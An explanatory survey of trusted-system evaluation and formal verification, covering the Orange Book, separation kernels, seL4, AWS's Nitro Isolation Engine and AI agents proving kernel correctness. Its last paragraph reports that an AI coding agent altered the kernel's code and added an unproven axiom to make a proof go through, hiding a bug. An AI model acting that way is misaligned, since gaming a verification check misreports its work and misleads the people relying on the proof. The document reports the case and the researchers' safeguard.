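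B1 replaced this wording. A team that thoroughly understood the system had to study its design documents, source code and object code. Its goal was to find all the flaws that would let a program outside the base read, change or delete data against the policy. It also had to make sure that no unauthorised program could stop the base from responding to other users. The developer had to remove or neutralise every flaw the team found, and the team then retested the base.

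B2 required the developer to correct each flaw and no longer mentioned neutralizing it. The tests also had to show that the base matched its written specification, and the team had to find the base "relatively resistant to penetration". B3 dropped the word "relatively", allowed no design flaws and only a few correctable mistakes in the code, and required "reasonable confidence that few remain". At A1, the tests compared the base with the formal specification, and testers could use the map from that specification to the source code to plan their attacks.

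A separate guideline set minimum resources for each division, the group of classes that share a letter:

| | Division C | Division B | Division A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | 2 people | 3 people | 3 people |
| New tests designed by the team | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Time spent on testing | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Minimum hands-on work | 20 hours in total | 30 hours per person | 50 hours per person |

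For division A, at least two members of the test team had to have completed a security test on another system, and one had to know the system being tested well enough to do work as hard as adding a device driver.

These minimums are low for a system meant to protect military secrets. Three people working 50 hours each put in 150 hours, less than four working weeks for one person. Anderson had already argued that a failed attack shows little about a system's security, and a few more weeks of attacks would not change that. The stronger reason to trust an A1 system had to come from its design and the documents that let other people check it.

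The book also does not define "relatively resistant" or "resistant." The second is stricter, but a reader cannot tell how much effort an attack should take in either case.

### One scale for features and assurance

The Orange Book could have rated features and assurance separately. In 1978, a panel led by Lee at a National Bureau of Standards workshop had compared systems on eight measures, four for protection mechanisms and four for assurance. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE later proposed that a developer should choose requirements for policy, mechanisms and assurance to suit the application. Her supporters argued that a system that only processed fixed transactions should not need every protection required of one that let remote users write programs.

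Schell argued against this from his experience of military purchasing, and his argument settled the dispute. Procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase, he said, but were not experts at comparing technical designs. They needed a short, ordered list they could match to a risk. If a system had to hold data from Confidential to Top Secret and serve remote users, the officer should be able to require a certain class "or higher" and look up which products qualified.

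Edwards took the labels from bond ratings. Within each letter, the lowest class had the number 1, so that nobody could later add an easier class below it. The Orange Book gives another reason for having few classes: moving from one to the next should take considerable work and make a real difference to the risks a system could face.

When reviewers asked for extra credit for features beyond a product's class, Schaefer and some colleagues objected that vendors would advertise features without the assurance to support them. For instance, a system could have labels and mandatory rules but enforce them with code that any competent attacker could bypass. Buyers might then trust it with data they would otherwise have kept off the machine.

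The cost of a single scale is easy to state. Let F be the highest class whose feature requirements a product meets, and A the highest class whose assurance requirements it meets. Then:

rating = the lower of F and A

Schaefer gives the example of KVM/370, a system that made one IBM computer behave like several separate machines, each with its own operating system. It satisfied the structural and formal verification requirements for A1. But its kernel only kept these virtual machines apart and did not distinguish the individual users inside them, so it could not provide the individual access control required at C1 or the individual accountability required at C2. Under the rules, he says, it would have received a D, the same grade as a product with no useful protection.

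European governments objected to this bundling because it left no grade for a simple device with very strong evidence that it worked correctly. For example, a box that lets data pass from an unclassified network to a secret one, but not back, might be simple enough for engineers to analyze completely. But it has no user accounts or files, so it lacks the features that even C1 requires. The Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published in 1991, separated features from assurance. A sponsor stated what the product was supposed to do, and evaluators graded the assurance from E0 to E6.

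The Orange Book acknowledges part of the problem in its preface, which says that the feature requirements may need interpretation for special equipment such as communications processors, while the assurance requirements apply to all systems as written. But the center's commercial evaluations concentrated on general-purpose operating systems, and the book had no separate grade for assurance alone.

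The Orange Book also drew criticism in the United States. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) found that the process gave no reward for security that exceeded the listed requirements or met them in an unexpected way. It also reported that many commercial users thought the criteria overemphasized preventing disclosure, and the council wanted more attention to keeping data correct. A bank, for example, may care more about a false entry in an account than about who reads the balance. The council called the Orange Book "only an interim stage" in setting down good practice.

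Separate ratings can make systems hard to compare. Schaefer thinks even experts will have trouble if every developer or buyer can assemble a different set of requirements. This supports Schell's case for a single scale for general-purpose systems, which he expected procurement officers to buy. The argument is much weaker for specialized devices, because the features they lack may be irrelevant to their job.

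Schaefer still defends the single scale, but he regrets that the authors never wrote down which requirements mattered most. For example, they thought it was obvious that tracing actions to individuals was less important under discretionary rules than under mandatory ones. He believes developers might have produced more A1 systems if the book had stated these priorities.

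## How is a trusted component kept apart from everything else?

The evidence behind an A1 rating is worth little if another program can alter the trusted base or get around it. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze. In 1984 Rushby pointed out that only the last requirement concerns the monitor itself, while the other two depend on its surroundings. He compared the monitor to a guard in a hallway who decides which vaults of classified folders each clerk may enter. The guard is useless if the clerks' offices have connecting doors. In a computer, the hardware and the small amount of software that controls it provide the walls.

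### One memory access

A modern processor has at least two privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that would change the memory protection, but code running in kernel mode can use all of these instructions.

The processor also translates the virtual addresses a program uses into physical addresses, using a page table that the kernel has filled in for that program. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, which are often 4,096 bytes.

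Suppose the clerk's program reads virtual address 20,500. That is 20 bytes into page 5, because 5 × 4,096 = 20,480. The clerk's table maps page 5 to real page 130 and permits only reading, so the processor reads real address 130 × 4,096 + 20 = 532,500. If the program tries to write there, the processor stops the instruction, switches to kernel mode and runs a kernel routine that usually ends the program. The major's data might be on the next real page, 131, but no entry in the clerk's table maps to that page, so the clerk's program has no address for it.

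The check is always invoked, because the processor translates every address the program uses. It is tamper-proof as long as user programs cannot write to the memory that holds the tables, and only kernel-mode code can choose which table the processor uses. It is harder to keep the trusted part small. The translation circuit is simple, but any code that runs in kernel mode can change the tables, and a conventional operating system can have millions of lines of such code.

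### One system call

The clerk's program cannot operate the disk itself, so it reads a file through a system call, a request to the kernel:

1. The program puts the request number, a file identifier and the address of a buffer for the data into the processor's registers. It then executes a special instruction.
2. The processor switches to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel chose when the machine started. These happen as a single step, so the program cannot run its own code in kernel mode or enter the kernel at a point beyond the checks.
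3. The kernel looks up in its own records which program made the call, and checks that this program may read the file.
4. The kernel checks that the buffer lies in memory the program may write to.
5. The kernel copies the data, restores the program's registers and returns to user mode.

Without step 4, the program could give an address inside the kernel and have the kernel overwrite its own tables with the contents of a file. The kernel must also make its own copy of the request before checking it, because otherwise another part of the program could change the buffer address after the check.

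The hardware guarantees only that the program enters the kernel at the correct entry point. The checks in steps 3 and 4 are ordinary code, and a programmer who omits either check from even one system call has broken the requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

### Devices that write to memory

Page tables restrict the processor, but a disk controller or network card can write to memory without the processor's help, using direct memory access (DMA). The driver gives the device a physical address. On the PDP-11 nothing checked that address, so drivers normally had to be inside the kernel.

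The Secure User Environment (SUE), a small British kernel for the PDP-11/34, avoided the danger by banning DMA. According to Rushby, special-purpose hardware made up for the lost efficiency. Most current machines use an input/output memory management unit, or IOMMU, which uses tables to translate the addresses that devices use. If the network card's table lists only the driver's buffers, the card cannot write anywhere else, even if the driver is hostile. The trusted software must control these tables too. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* describes a small open-source kernel whose latest release turns this protection on by default on AMD machines that have the hardware.

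### Rushby's case against one policy

These mechanisms keep programs apart, but a designer still has to decide what rules the kernel should enforce. In a 1981 paper, Rushby blamed the trouble with spoolers and the ACCAT Guard on the idea that a kernel should impose a single policy on the whole system. He argued that even if a system has one policy toward the outside world, the rules for each part depend on that part's job.

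He asked designers to imagine every function on its own computer, connected to the others only by cables. Each user has a private machine with a line to a shared file server. If there are no other lines between users at different security levels, only the file server needs to be trusted to keep their files secret. The server runs only one program, and users cannot program it.

A shared server of this kind must be trusted even when its users obey the read and write rules. In his 1984 paper, Rushby imagined a filing clerk in the Unclassified vault, which holds 26 folders of different sizes. A Secret-level clerk, who may read anything there, fetches the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. The filing clerk notes the order, turns the numbers into letters and gets the word ENIGMA, which he can pass to any Unclassified colleague.

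The separate machines would still depend on one another. A print server, for example, needs the file server to delete spool files at every level. Rushby replied to this concern that a kernel-based system has the same dependencies, but they are harder to see. "Delete this spool file" is a precise request that someone can analyze, whereas a spooler's exemption from the write rule permits far more than deletion. This is a good answer for the spooler, but the designer must still show that the rules for all the parts together enforce the policy for the whole system.

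### The secure network front end

His main example was a secure network front end, a device that encrypts what a host computer sends over a network. Its policy is that the host's user data must never reach the network in readable form (cleartext).

```
host --- red --- crypto --- black --- network
          |                   |
          +----- censor ------+
             (the bypass)
```

The red component handles the host's communication protocols, and the black component handles the network's. The crypto device encrypts data on its way from red to black. But black must be able to read some information, such as each packet's destination, so a second, unencrypted channel called the cleartext bypass connects the two. A program in the bypass, called the censor, checks that whatever passes looks like legitimate protocol traffic.

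Suppose the host sends the text "Convoy leaves at 0600" to machine 12. Red sends the text to the crypto device and a header over the bypass. The header gives the destination as machine 12 and the length as 21 characters. The censor confirms that 12 is a valid machine number and 21 a permitted length. Black then attaches the header to the encrypted text and transmits both.

If an attacker wrote black's software, it could lose packets or send them to the wrong place, but it would have no cleartext to reveal. If the attacker wrote red's software instead, it would have the message but could send it toward the network only through the crypto device, which would encrypt it, or the censor, which would reject a header with "Convoy leaves" in it.

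If both components are hostile, red can still signal to black through choices that look legitimate. For example, if each header has a priority field with 16 permitted values and red may choose any of them, one header can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits of secret data, and 100 headers a second can carry 400 bits a second. A stricter censor could close that route by setting the priority itself. Rushby expected a fairly simple censor to reduce such leaks to an acceptable level.

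| Part | What an attacker who controlled it could do | Trusted for secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Red software | leak only what the censor lets through | no |
| Black software | lose or misdirect packets | no |
| Crypto device | send cleartext to black | yes |
| Censor software | let whole messages through the bypass | yes |
| Separation between the parts | give red another route to black or the network | yes |

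Red's software was too large and complex to verify, in Rushby's view, and this design makes it unnecessary to do so. The only software in the four components that anyone has to verify is the censor's. (For a policy that every message must arrive, red and black would be inside the trusted base as well.)

Red may communicate with black only through the crypto device and the censor. A kernel that enforced the military rules would not help much with this requirement. The write rule forbids sending encrypted text from a secret source to a public network, so both the crypto device and the censor would need exemptions.

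### A kernel that only separates

Components in separate boxes are physically isolated. To save money, a designer may want to put them all on one processor, and Rushby proposed a separation kernel for this purpose. The kernel gives each component an environment that the component cannot distinguish from a machine of its own, and provides the permitted channels between components. It enforces no wider policy, and the censor needs no special privileges from it.

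The SUE was such a kernel. It gave each component, which Rushby called a regime, a fixed area of memory and exclusive control of its own devices. It did no scheduling, so a regime ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. One regime could stop all the others from running, which Rushby counted as a reliability problem because the whole machine had a single job. Apart from the channels, the kernel did little more than protect memory, switch between regimes and pass signals from devices to the regimes that owned them. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data.

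### Proof of separability

To verify a separation kernel, the verifier must show that it has no channels other than the permitted ones. Rushby's method first "cuts" the permitted channels. A channel in software is an object X that one regime writes and another reads. The verifier replaces it with two unconnected objects, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader. If the regimes are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Rushby admitted that the argument might look specious, because it proves something about an altered system. He argued that only a few names have changed, so people can fully understand the difference.

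The next step is to prove isolation. Let RED(X) be the part of the machine's state X that belongs to the red regime, arranged as if red had a private machine, and define BLACK(X) in the same way. Suppose the kernel performs an operation c for red. Two conditions must hold:

RED(c(X)) = r(RED(X))

BLACK(c(X)) = BLACK(X)

Here r is the operation that red's private machine would have performed. The first condition means red gets the result it would get on its own machine, and the second means nothing changes for black.

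For example, red might have 7 in a register while the kernel has black's value for that register, 3, stored in memory. To switch the processor from red to black, the kernel stores the 7 and loads the 3. The physical register has changed, but red's value is still 7 and black's is still 3, so both conditions hold. If a faulty kernel failed to load the 3, black would resume with red's 7, which would break the second condition. Information flow analysis, the usual method at the time, used only the regime each variable belonged to. It would reject even the correct switch, because an operation for red accesses black's data.

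Four further conditions deal with devices and the order of events. Only red's own devices may affect red, and their effect must depend only on red's state and what the devices do. Red's outputs, and the next operation the kernel performs for red, must depend only on red's state. Rushby saw the treatment of devices as a major advantage over information flow analysis, which could not deal with interrupts, the signals devices send to get a response from the processor. In 1981 he was still preparing realistic applications of the method.

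### Capabilities

The SUE's regimes and channels were fixed, but a general-purpose machine must start programs and open channels while it runs. Capabilities are one way to control this. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Each capability corresponds to one cell of the access matrix, and the system stores it with the subject.

seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves drivers, file systems and most other services to programs in user mode. It is known for the proof that its code meets its specification, and it uses capabilities throughout. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own memory, and programs refer to them by number. When a program tries to send a message with capability 3, the kernel checks entry 3 in that program's table. If the entry contains a channel with permission to send, the kernel delivers the message. If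 the entry is empty or permits only receiving, the request fails. A program can't gain access by making up numbers, because a number only selects from the capabilities the program already holds.

On seL4, the front end's wiring diagram would become a list of capabilities. Red would get permission to send to the crypto device and the censor, and black would get permission to receive from them. Neither would hold a capability for a channel or memory that connects them directly. When seL4 starts, it gives capabilities for the machine's remaining resources to a first program, which hands them out to the others. The kernel enforces this distribution without checking whether it keeps red and black apart, so the first program has to be trusted. A mistake in its list could connect red to black.

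Capabilities also help against the clerk's Trojan horse, which relied on having all the major's permissions. If the formatting program held only a capability for the document it was formatting, its hidden lines could not refer to the cargo file. The designer must also control how capabilities spread. In seL4, a program can pass a capability to another program only over a channel for which it holds a separate "grant" permission.

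### Hypervisors

Few companies want to rewrite their software for a new kernel. A hypervisor instead separates whole operating systems by giving each one a virtual machine that behaves like a real computer. Rushby compared his separation kernel to an early hypervisor, IBM's VM/370, but noted two differences. A separation kernel doesn't need to imitate the underlying hardware, and it must provide channels between some of the regimes it separates.

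Processors support hypervisors with an additional privilege level, more powerful than an ordinary kernel's, and a second stage of address translation. In the earlier example, the clerk's page table led from page 5 to page 130. Inside a virtual machine, page 130 is not yet a real page. A second table, which the hypervisor controls, might lead from 130 to real page 9,040 for one virtual machine and to 77,312 for another. An attacker who takes over an operating system can rewrite its page tables, but every address still goes through the second table, so the attacker can reach everything in that virtual machine but nothing in the others. Other designs use extra privilege levels in a similar way. RISC-V International's *Implementing Application Processor TEEs* (2025) describes software in the processor's M-mode that keeps supervisor environments apart.

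Hypervisors can grow large too, because they also schedule virtual machines, allocate memory and run devices. Amazon recently split one of its hypervisors for this reason.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, often running several customers' machines on one server. Its Nitro Hypervisor has kept these machines apart since 2017, but it has also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this complexity made it much harder to prove that the machines were isolated. AWS therefore wrote a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that only handles isolation, and cites Rushby's separation kernel as the model. The engine became available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5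 processor, where it is always on.

The Nitro Isolation Engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the second-stage translation tables (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). It handles all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor still decides when to create virtual machines, what resources they get, when they run and when to move them. But it no longer has privileged access to customers' data and must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state.

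When the hypervisor gives a new customer memory that another customer has just released, it can choose which memory to give but cannot change the translation table. The engine checks the request and erases the memory before anyone reuses it. A hostile hypervisor could still keep the new customer's machine from running, because the engine does not control scheduling.

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof, to establish four properties:

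- **Functional correctness:** each verified operation does what its specification requires. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running asks the engine to turn it on, the engine returns a particular error code and changes nothing else.
- **No runtime errors:** the code never reaches an error that would stop it.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.
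- **Confidentiality and integrity:** no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

In the proof, confidentiality means that if two states of the system look the same to an observer but may contain different secrets, they must still look the same after any step. Amazon Science gives the example of a program that violates this by setting a public register to 1 depending on the value of a private one, which reveals something about the private value to anyone who sees the public register. The formal property exempts information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. Rushby cut his permitted channels before proving isolation for much the same reason. The integrity property, that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged, closely resembles his condition for black.

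The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 described functional correctness "for all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues wrote in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof covered only the main operations for managing virtual machines, their power controls, various utility functions and part of the handling of memory faults. It did not yet cover PCI devices, such as network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller. The gap is important because devices can use DMA to bypass memory protection, a well-known method of attack. For now, AWS relies on testing and review for the unproven parts. Saidi notes that the proofs also assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

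The engine is therefore only part of the trusted base. In AWS's servers, separate hardware called Nitro Cards handles input and output. A hostile card could presumably expose any unencrypted data that passed through it, no matter how well the engine protected main memory.

Amazon Science describes Nitro as the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. Saidi makes the broader claim that it is the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia Engineering (2021) had already described a research system, SeKVM, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

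### The price of separation

Every switch between components takes time. Rushby noted that sending every message between programs through a separate checking component would double the number of communication steps. He preferred to put the checks in the component that managed each resource, which a program had to contact anyway. Hardware can take over much of the work of separating components. AWS says a server running the Nitro Hypervisor performs almost the same as one without a hypervisor, but this is the company's own description and predates the isolation engine.

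Finer separation can impose more limits on workloads. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a service that gives each workload a small virtual machine, or sandbox, with its own kernel. Without it, workloads on the same machine commonly share a kernel. AWS does not charge extra for the service, but the workloads cannot directly use a graphics processor, and each virtual processor supports at most five sandboxes. On machines whose processor cores each run two threads at once, customers get half the computing power.

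The engineering effort is easier to see. The isolation engine's models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026, even though its designers had kept it small and planned to verify it from the start. Amazon's engineers also had to define a subset of Rust simple enough to reason about, and they separately verified the locks that coordinate several processors, using other tools. One was Verus, which *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes as a way to check Rust code against a mathematical specification. AWS has promised to maintain the proofs as it adds features, so each feature added to the engine will require proof work that the same feature in the hypervisor would not.

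## How can anyone establish that the trusted part is correct?

Good separation reduces the amount of code that has to be correct, but someone still has to check whether it is. The available methods are testing, expert review and mathematical proof, which give different kinds of evidence.

### Testing, review and proof

The check for whether one security level dominates another is small enough to show the difference. A program can store a set of categories as a row of bits, with a 1 for each category in the set. Let C be the reader's row and D the file's. If the reader's rank is high enough, the program should allow access exactly when:

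D AND (NOT C) = 0

NOT C has a 1 for each category the reader lacks, so the left side has a 1 for each of the file's categories that the reader lacks.

Suppose a programmer writes "C AND D ≠ 0" instead, which checks only that the two sets have a category in common. A tester tries two files with a reader cleared only for NUCLEAR, and the program correctly allows the NUCLEAR file and refuses the CRYPTO file. But the program would also wrongly let the same reader open a file marked both NUCLEAR and CRYPTO.

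Another test would catch this mistake, but nobody can run every test. With four ranks and 60 categories, a level takes 62 bits, so there are 2¹²⁴ pairs of levels, or about 2 × 10³⁷. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 10²⁰ years.

A reviewer who is an expert might notice the mistake by reading the code. The reviewer can also ask whether the rule itself is right, which tests against the rule cannot show. But the result depends on the reviewer's skill and attention, and the code is much harder to follow when several programs run at once and can interrupt each other.

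A proof covers all the pairs together, for any number of categories. The left side of the correct formula has a 1 in a given position exactly when the file has that category and the reader lacks it. The whole row is therefore zero exactly when the reader has all the file's categories, which is the condition C ⊇ D.

MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, who said as early as 1967 that code receiving interrupts must be "certified as error free for all possible inputs and timing".

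### From policy to hardware

The proof above is about a formula, and a running computer is several steps away from it. A full verification is a chain that starts with the policy model and ends with the hardware:

| Link | What someone has to show | What A1 required |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model to specification | every operation in the design obeys the policy | proof where tools existed, argument elsewhere |
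| Specification to source code | the program does what the specification describes | informal argument and tests |
| Source code to machine code | the compiler translated the program correctly | no proof |
| Machine code to hardware | the processor carries out each instruction as its definition requires | no proof, only an informal match between the hardware mechanisms and the specification |

A mistake at any link can invalidate the work above it. Even if the specification is correct, the source code may compare two security levels the wrong way round. Even if the source code is correct, a faulty compiler may omit the comparison. If every link holds, a suitable property of the specification also holds for the machine.

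Nibaldi's 1979 proposal increased the verification requirements in stages. As MacKenzie and Pottinger explain, her level 4 required a proof that a detailed specification met the policy model, level 5 extended the proof to the source code, and level 6 added an analysis of the machine code. The Orange Book's A1 stopped at roughly her level 4, in large part because of the experience of the first verification projects.

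### The first projects

In 1973 SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS). Its formal specification filled 400 pages. The team did much work on proving that the specification met the security model, but less on proving the code correct. By 1980 team members were suggesting that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

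In the late 1970s, a group at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) set out to verify a kernel for running Unix securely on a PDP-11, starting with its low-level code. The group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and never finished, though the developers maintained that they could have with enough resources.

The Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program of over 4,000 lines, was one of the few early verification projects to be completed. Its verifiers used Gypsy, a system from the University of Texas. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a 1987 estimate, based on this project, that a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. There were fewer than 200 such specialists, according to the same estimate.

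Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, became the first system to earn an A1 rating, in 1985. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code in the language Pascal, and the trusted software outside the kernel had about 10,000 more in C. At the pace of the Encrypted Packet Interface, a proof of the kernel's code would have taken:

- at 6 lines a day: 10,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,700 working days, or about 7 person-years
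- at 2 lines a day: 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 working days, or 20 person-years

These figures assume 250 working days a year, and including the other trusted software would double them. Honeywell didn't have to do this work, because A1 required only a proof of the design. Even that took a very large effort. The tools were slow and could not process a complex specification completely, so the verifiers did many parts by hand.

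*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) identifies Kit as the first kernel whose code was verified directly. It consisted of about 300 lines of machine language written for an imaginary computer.

### The dispute over design proof

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who wrote the theorem prover that checked Kit, thought A1's compromise was indefensible. In 1985 they argued that a program with a verified design should not be trusted until someone shows that the running program implements the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote a specification and proved properties of that specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Department of Defense had published standards authorizing it.

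Peter Neumann, who had worked on the SRI system, defended design proof. He thought that proving everything from the hardware up to the application was untenable, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished, and that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw the quickest benefit in discovering that a design was no good, so he treated proof mainly as a way to find flaws.

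The System Development Corporation's early projects fit Boyer and Moore's description. Its programmers could not understand the formal specifications, so the company assigned them to a separate team of mathematicians. The programmers finished the code first, and the mathematicians ended up writing the specification from it. By then, a proof about the specification could no longer guide the design.

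The company did better with Blacker, a set of network security devices that it began in 1984. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians read the code, which uncovered problems early. The team wrote and proved each specification about three times, on average, before it was satisfied. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991. This collaboration addressed the complaint about unrelated teams, but people still had to read carefully to check that the code matched the specification.

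### The seL4 proof

In 2009 a group in Australia closed that gap for a kernel meant for practical use. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel always behaves as its specification allows. The group built the proof in Isabelle/HOL, the proof program that Amazon later used for its isolation engine.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The 4,900-line abstract specification describes what each system call does. The 13,000-line executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the 8,700-line C program itself. The group proved that the C program refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Refinement means that the more detailed version does nothing that the less detailed version rules out.

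Suppose the abstract description keeps the programs that are ready to run as a set, {P, Q, R}, while the C code keeps them in a linked list, where each entry points to the next and the previous one. The verifier defines a relation between the two, which holds when the list is well formed and contains exactly the members of the set. Removing Q from the set leaves {P, R}. To remove Q from the list, the C code must make P point forward to R and R point back to P. If the programmer forgot to update the second pointer, the list would no longer be well formed, and the verifier could not complete the proof.

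In general, let s be a state of the C program, σ a state of the specification, and R the relation between them. The verifier has to show:

if R(s, σ) holds and the program can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the program and its specification start in related states, every later step of the program matches a step that the specification permits. The model allows user programs to do anything, so the proof covers malicious ones. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or uses a null pointer, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

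Most of the effort went into invariants, facts that must be true before and after every operation, such as "these two objects do not overlap in memory". Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. A bad pointer anywhere in the kernel could break an invariant, so they had to check each invariant against the whole kernel.

The full proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. About nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, since the proof left out 1,200 lines of boot code. Counting only the 11 person-years, the group verified about 2.7 lines per working day, no faster than the rate for the Encrypted Packet Interface. The researchers expected a similar kernel to take six person-years with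 the existing tools, or about five lines a day.

The kernel sent messages between programs nearly as fast as a similar kernel that used handwritten assembly code, taking 224 processor cycles compared with 206. The fast message-passing code was not yet part of the proof in 2009, but the group verified it later.

The defects they found are relevant to Neumann's dispute with Boyer and Moore. The first stage, which compared the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design. That supports Neumann's view that work on the design brings benefits first. Student projects and a port to another processor then exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. All 144 were coding mistakes that a proof of the design alone would have missed. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the programmers had worked from a design that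 was already verified.

### What seL4 still took for granted

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and cache management were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* later described a proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted for that code. The verification still assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the boot code were correct.

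seL4's design also leaves decisions about memory allocation to programs outside the kernel, which made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues pointed out that these programs are still part of the trusted computing base, although they can be verified separately.

### Noninterference

A kernel proven to meet its specification can still leak secrets if the specification allows it. In the early 1980s, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a definition that addresses secrecy directly. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

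Let α be any sequence of actions by a secret program and a public program, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the secret program's actions. The secret program does not interfere with the public one if, for every α:

what the public program sees after α = what it sees after purge(α)

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a system that fails this test without breaking the military read and write rules. To prevent confusion, the system refuses to let anyone change a file while someone else is reading it. Take this sequence:

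1. The secret program starts to read an unclassified file.
2. The public program tries to write to the file, and the system refuses.

Without step 1, the system would accept the write. The public program can therefore tell whether the secret program is reading, and the secret program can send one bit at a time by choosing whether to read. To satisfy noninterference, the system would have to give the public program the same response whether or not the secret program is reading.

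Refinement alone does not preserve secrecy. If a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, code that returns the value of a secret bit meets the specification but reveals the secret. The verifiers therefore had to deal with the choices the specification left open before they could extend a proof of secrecy to the code.

The later seL4 proofs include a theorem of this kind, which holds when the machine's capabilities keep the programs apart. The theorem also limits how the kernel may share the processor among programs, because that sharing could otherwise serve as a covert channel. Until 2026 the proof required one fixed timetable compiled into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, reports that developers can now load timetables while the system runs, so a system can use one for starting up and another for normal work.

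Moving the proofs to another type of processor is slow. For 64-bit Arm processors, Proofcraft announced functional correctness in 2024, protection against unauthorized changes in 2025, and confidentiality in August 2026.

### AI systems that write kernel proofs

The seL4 proofs have become a test for AI systems that write proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The model proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems, and Isabelle checked every proof. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, by GPT-4, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

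For each theorem, the model received the exact statement and the relevant definitions and earlier results. Choosing those statements is much of the work in a large verification project. General-purpose models also had trouble with the project's own conventions. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two of them identified a theorem as part of seL4 but misused a proof command that its developers rely on, and they kept failing after receiving the error messages.

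By autumn 2026, AI agents had gone from filling in single proofs to verifying a whole kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processors at once, and was not designed for verification.

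The two researchers took 102 days, including the time to develop their method, and spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. If both worked on it every day, they verified about 33 lines per person per day, roughly 12 times the seL4 pace. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things.

The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and related definitions, and software tools generated another 330,000. The agents' part is about 190 lines for each line of xv6, compared with about 23 for seL4. Much of the difference arises because this proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. The correctness of the compiler, the assembly code and the boot code therefore no longer has to be assumed.

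The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates a RISC-V machine. The emulator starts with a certain memory feature on, but the RISC-V specification requires that feature to start off. The kernel never switched it on, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification. The researchers noticed this when they had to account for every possible memory access in the proof.

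The link between the model and the hardware still depends on testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the machine with the emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the disk in their model completed requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. They had to correct the model and then repair the proof. The theorem also does not include noninterference or guarantee that a program will finish.

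### What people still supplied

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about 160,000 words. Many were simple requests, such as to finish a particular proof, but the long ones contained design decisions. The agents were good at proving precise statements but bad at inventing useful concepts. When they worked on the file system, they described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. The researchers also had to work out which part of the kernel controlled which data when several processors were running.

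Some failures would have been more serious without oversight. While trying to verify a function that allocates file records, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. These changes hid a bug that the agent had not noticed. The researchers guarded against such additions by having the checker list every axiom that the final theorem used.

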